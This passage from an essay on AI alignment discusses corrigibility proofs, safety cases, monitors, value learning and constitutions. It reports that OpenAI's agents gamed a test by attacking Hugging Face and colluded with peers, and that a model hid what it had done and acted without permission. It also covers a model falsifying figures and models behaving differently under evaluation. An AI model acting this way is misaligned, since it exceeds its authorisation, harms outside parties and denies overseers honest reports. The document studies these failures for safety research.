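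Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy for these objectives is to wait, protect the switch, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. He also proves that a machine can accept every correction and still leave people worse off. To prove that people benefit, he has to assume further that the person refuses every action that, given what they know, is worse than switching off, and that switching off is worth at least zero on average. The person therefore has to make the value judgements that the machine doesn't. The smoker might break the first assumption by approving every packet of cigarettes. The second might fail for the machine that controls the dam, because switching it off during a storm would be a disaster.

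In practice a machine would have to learn these objectives, and Nayebi gives an upper limit on how often it would then fail. His abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires the error to stay below a fixed threshold in every possible situation, which no finite set of tests can establish. The measures he suggests for language models are also proxies. For example, he would judge truthfulness by checking a model's statements against retrieved documents, and under his definition someone who misleads with carefully chosen true statements counts as fully truthful.

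The guarantee for tasks with many rounds is weaker than the abstract suggests. It requires three safety margins to exceed

2Mγ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible value of the task. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while M is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9. A machine like that cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one, so it can hardly plan ahead. Even with γ at 0.1, the limit on the probability of failure contains a factor that passes a billion after ten rounds. The ordering of the objectives may still be a good design for a machine that plans further ahead, but this theorem doesn't show that it is safe.

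### From proofs to safety cases

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, led by Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has since cancelled the part meant to develop a general-purpose method for using AI with such safeguards. ARIA (2025) explained that it would probably have selected no team for the work, because it expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, directs the programme. In 2026 it focuses on mathematical tools for assurance and their use in cybersecurity.

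ARIA attributed the change to rapid progress in AI, so it doesn't show that the original plan was impossible. But many rules in cybersecurity are easy to state, such as who may read a file, and the programme could produce valuable proofs there without a formal definition of harm.

AI companies have begun to use a broader kind of argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and could do so with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges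 that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The oven button shows how a safety case differs from a proof. A proof would establish that the oven's design keeps the heat off until someone presses the button. A safety case could include that proof, but it would also need evidence that the factory wired the oven as designed, that the robot can't press the button itself and that people rarely press it by accident. A safety case can therefore support the assumptions that a proof depends on. But somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, whereas a simple program can check each step of a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for safety cases that give quantitative guarantees.

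Evidence about several safeguards is difficult to combine. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. If the second also misses half of the actions the first misses, both will miss one in 2,000. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, so that a failure in one need not lead to harm. In July, OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the company learned that it shouldn't rely only on isolating its models. A safety case would have to show how far the remaining layers share weaknesses.

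OpenAI had also just cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with a task without asking permission. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's new guidelines would be enough, but thought following them fully would greatly improve on current practice. Honesty and waiting for permission are also two of Nayebi's objectives, and OpenAI measured them here by testing. The poor results justified holding the model back, though good results would have been weaker evidence for releasing it.

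## Knowing human values and acting on them

Russell expected machines to learn human values from books, films and the web as well as by watching people directly. In 2015 he told Quanta Magazine that these sources hold an enormous amount of information about what people do and what others think of it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". In his 2023 talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, he described the written record as largely about people doing things and other people being upset about it.

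Developers have since trained language models to predict the next word in much of that record. These models offer a test of Russell's expectation, but "learning human values" from text can mean several things. A model may predict that most people would condemn reading a flatmate's diary. It may represent the values of one person, such as Ann, who cares far more about keeping her diary private than about her money. And those values may guide what the model does, so that it leaves the diary shut even when reading it would help with a task. A model could learn values in the first two senses without acting on them.

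### Predicting what people will condemn

Language models predict average moral judgments well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, an early system trained on 1.75 million human judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. The survey also covers tests on the Moral Machine, a study that collected decisions from 230 countries about dilemmas faced by self-driving cars. Larger language models closely match the overall preferences in that study but exaggerate them. For instance, if 60% of people would spare the younger of two pedestrians, a model may spare the younger almost every time.

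Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found a similar pattern in everyday decisions. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. Two language models wrote possible responses to each, expressing ten basic values such as security, tradition and self-direction. Ten models and 47 people (after excluding eight who failed attention checks) then chose among four responses at a time. The average person and the average model favoured the ten values in nearly the same order and proportions, with a correlation of 0.99 out of a possible 1. The models' preferences were stronger than people's, though, a difference that correlation doesn't measure.

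A high score on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a high score on slightly different ones. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people and models gave nearly identical moral ratings to existing scenarios. Rewording the scenarios weakened the correlation considerably, because it affected people's and models' ratings differently. For example, people would probably judge "she hid the letter to spare her brother" differently from "she hid the letter to spite her brother", but a model that relied on the resemblance between the sentences might not. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind current ones, so the drop may be smaller today.

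### From the average to a particular person

A machine that serves individuals has to do more than match the average. If 60% of customers like coffee and 40% like tea, those figures don't determine what a drinks machine should serve the next customer. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, whether American or Chinese companies had built them. Between two people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that range is noise, since each person answered only about 110 questions and gave the same answer to a repeated question just 69% of the time. A few extreme results are also likely by chance among 1,081 pairs of people, but noise probably doesn't explain the whole range.

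The models could represent values other than their usual ones when told which to use. Four of them correctly picked the response that best expressed a given value 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when asked to play a person who strongly holds that value, with a largest drop of 6.6%. Huang and colleagues interpret this drop as resistance to role-play. It may also reflect a reasonable reading of the instruction, because someone who cares a lot about security doesn't always choose the most secure option. The researchers supplied the value in both tests, whereas Russell's machine would have to infer it from the person's behavior.

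Everyone in that study was born and lived in the United States, and results for other countries are much less consistent. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral scores with survey answers, country by country. On data from the World Values Survey, one of Google's Gemma models followed local opinion in many countries, while some large Llama models had correlations near or below zero. On data from the Pew Research Center, no model did well in every country. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models underestimate how much countries disagree and lean towards the liberal views common in rich Western democracies. The models it tested included GPT-2, which is very old, but larger models and those trained in several languages did not clearly do better.

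Asking a question in another language can also change a model's answer without making it more faithful to the values of people who speak that language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that in English, Russian and Chinese, models were more likely to call an action permissible when the wording stressed care or fairness, and less likely when it stressed loyalty, authority or sanctity. The models' judgments showed only scattered matches with the values of native speakers who had judged the same kind of dilemma.

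Researchers can also look for values inside a model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that a simple linear formula, applied to a network's internal activity, can detect which moral concerns a text raises. This suggests that the network represents those concerns in some form, though nobody trained it specifically to do so. But information that researchers can read out of a network need not affect its behavior. The same paper cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity.

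Russell was therefore largely right that machines could learn a great deal about human values from books and the web. This still isn't the proof he hoped for, because a learner needs a rationality model to interpret writing, just as it does to interpret any other behaviour. Huang and colleagues also gave people a standard questionnaire about their values, and their answers correlated at only 0.41 with the values they favoured in the scenarios (0.32 for the models). Deciding whether to trust what people say or what they choose requires a normative assumption, however much text a learner has read. Russell added in 2023 that there are whole areas of the universe in which people have never had to choose, so the record contains no evidence about what they would want there.

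### Whether values are now easy to specify

Some researchers had expected that even knowing human values would be difficult for AI systems. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once imagined a man who wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building. A genie could grant the literal wish by throwing her out of the building. The man didn't specify that she should be safe, and a full list of everything he left unspecified would be very long.

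Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had weakened this argument. His case has three steps:

1. The institute's researchers had said it would be hard to write an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can.
2. People can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good, and usually get a sensible answer. They can read that answer, which makes it more useful than knowledge hidden somewhere in a machine that might lie or stay silent.
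3. Developers are therefore close to having such a function, so specifying human values is easier than the institute had suggested.

Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that alignment is easy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that the hard part was always making it prefer those things. He argued that good predictions don't remove this difficulty, just as smooth ball bearings don't make a perpetual motion machine possible. In his view, the complexity of values still matters because developers have to get something complicated into a machine's preferences, where mistakes are more dangerous than in its predictions.

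One reader suggested that the complicated part might now be very short, since a program could contain the instruction to ask GPT what is good. Another objected that an instruction to ring a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. The comparison is fair as a point about motivation, but GPT, unlike a stranger on the phone, can judge millions of outcomes while a machine is in training. Barnett's argument is therefore good evidence that developers can now easily get a usable description of ordinary human values. That description may not be safe to optimise, since a powerful search tends to find the cases that a proxy misjudges.

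Participants in the debate also disagreed about what it means for a machine to prefer something. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the real question is whether they would keep doing so under pressure, such as when users try to trick them or they work alone for a long time. Researchers can at least partly test this version of the question.

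### What the theorems assume about a machine's aims

An assistance game assumes the machine's motivation, because it defines the machine's reward as the human's reward. The theorems show what a machine with that motivation would do. Suppose a robot can finish the shopping only by using a neighbour's bank card, and it is 99% sure that its owner would object. If the robot maximises its owner's reward, it will normally not use the card.

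Another robot might have the same beliefs but value a finished task at 1 and give her objection no weight. It would use the card whether it was 99% or 99.9% confident that she would object. Like the drinks machine that sells whatever has the highest margin, it can know people's values perfectly without acting on them.

Developers of language models can't directly choose the objective a model pursues. Training adjusts the numbers in a network, often billions of them, bit by bit so that the output scores better. The score determines which network the developers end up with, but it doesn't have to be what that network pursues. Suppose one network tries to be helpful and another tries to look helpful. If the trainers can check every answer, both may receive the same scores, and training then won't favour either. The two networks differ on answers that nobody can check. The theorems about assistance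 games could cover the network that tries to be helpful, but they don't establish whether that is the network the developers have.

Inferring a network's aims from its behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning with the roles reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that people's behaviour alone doesn't identify their aims. The same is true of a network, so its good behaviour in training doesn't prove that its aims are good. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one commenter argued that the outcome depends on which goals are simplest for a network that already understands the world well. Nobody has proved that serving people is a simpler goal than winning their approval.

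Some systems are closer to the machine in the theorems. The Minecraft assistant, for example, explicitly searched for moves that would raise the score it shared with the human. A language model that just produces the next word has no separate search component whose objective an engineer could inspect.

Training on human writing may also give a machine goals it shouldn't have, as Russell warned in his 2023 talk. He distinguished common goals from indexical ones. People who share a common goal, such as painting a wall or limiting climate change, are satisfied whoever achieves it. An indexical goal refers to the person who has it. A robot shouldn't want coffee for itself because a person wants some, and someone who wants to rule the universe won't be content if a robot rules it instead. Much of what people write, from job applications to pleas for mercy, serves indexical goals. Russell concludes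 that "Imitation learning is not alignment," because a machine that learns to imitate such writing may acquire the goals along with the style.

He presents this as possible, depending on which goals a system learns. A model can also write a convincing plea for mercy without wanting mercy, as a novelist can. But the distinction shows why a machine might become less safe by resembling people more closely. If it perfectly copied the human wish to stay in charge, it would compete with the people it copied.

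### Knowing better and doing it anyway

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how often models act against their own moral judgments. He wrote the study plan in advance and had two other language models generate 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn the hospital a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. Each tested model first read about Dana and said which action was right. In a separate conversation, it played Dana and chose from the same options. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of its 32 attempts as Dana.

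In the scenarios that passed a screening based on this model's own actions, about one time in five it took the option it had judged wrong. The model could reason before judging but had to act at once, which might explain some of the mismatch between its judgments and actions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also tested versions without the bonus or the threat to anyone's job, and the model contradicted itself less often in those.

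His most informative comparison involves two models built from the same network, Llama 3.1. Both were first trained on the same text, so they had the same chance to learn about human values. Meta's version acted against its own judgment under pressure, while Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 had trained further by a different method, showed no detectable gap. Two other models, from Alibaba and OpenAI, showed none either. So the gap isn't inevitable, and it depends on what developers do after that initial training. However, these were small models choosing from a menu in a short story. A model that enters 29 minutes may be imitating what a frightened employee would do, which would be a mild case of Russell's copied goals.

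A much more serious case occurred in the real world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had received tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and about 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

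Many of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One did so and then continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical concerns led one agent to decline to take part and another to refuse to restart or delete the company's machines, although it continued the intrusion. METR found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

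Unlike the robot that put the cat in the oven, which had failed to learn something about families, these agents had the relevant information but gave it too little weight. In an assistance game, knowing that the user hadn't authorised the attack would have counted strongly against it. Here that knowledge seems to have counted for less than the score or helping other agents.

The evidence has limits. METR's check on whether agents understood that they were breaking the rules covered only 10 to 30 records, and its investigators relied heavily on an AI model to read and summarise the material, which was one of the two models involved in the incident. Written reasoning may also leave out what drives a choice. METR didn't study how training had produced the behaviour. The agents' loyalty to one another could have been copied from people, but it could also come from more direct training, as one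 researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings.

### What a written constitution specifies

Although developers can't write aims directly into a network, they can write down what they want those aims to be. A model's constitution is a document of principles, such as being honest or asking before doing anything irreversible, and it may state which principle takes priority when two conflict. As Großmann explains, the Constitutional AI method uses written principles to generate feedback for training. For example, a model might compare two draft answers and judge which fits the principles better. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

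Like the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a constitution exists before the model starts work, and people can argue about it. The timing matters because, as Großmann points out, people who decide what they intended only after seeing the result can describe almost any harm as unintended. With a constitution, they can check whether the model did what the text required.

A constitution doesn't guarantee that a model will act on human values. Suppose the text tells a household robot to respect the family's privacy. The principle may be incomplete, since it doesn't mention guests. The model that supplies the feedback may miss subtle intrusions, so the robot learns to avoid only the obvious ones. Even if the feedback is accurate in every training case, the robot may learn to stay out of bedrooms instead of learning to respect privacy, and then intrude on a private conversation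 in the kitchen. Großmann calls this last kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

Following written rules more closely can't correct mistakes in them. Reblitz-Richardson found that when models were asked to reason about what was at stake before acting, their choices moved back towards their own judgments. He then tested scenarios where following a written approval rule would harm somebody who wasn't present. Reasoning still moved two of the models towards the rule and away from protecting that person. For a third, Meta's version of Llama, the effect of reasoning shrank to about a seventh of its earlier size, and the model tended to contact whoever could give approval.

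Developers can test whether a model follows its constitution, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models further on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, although the texts had not taught them about harm.
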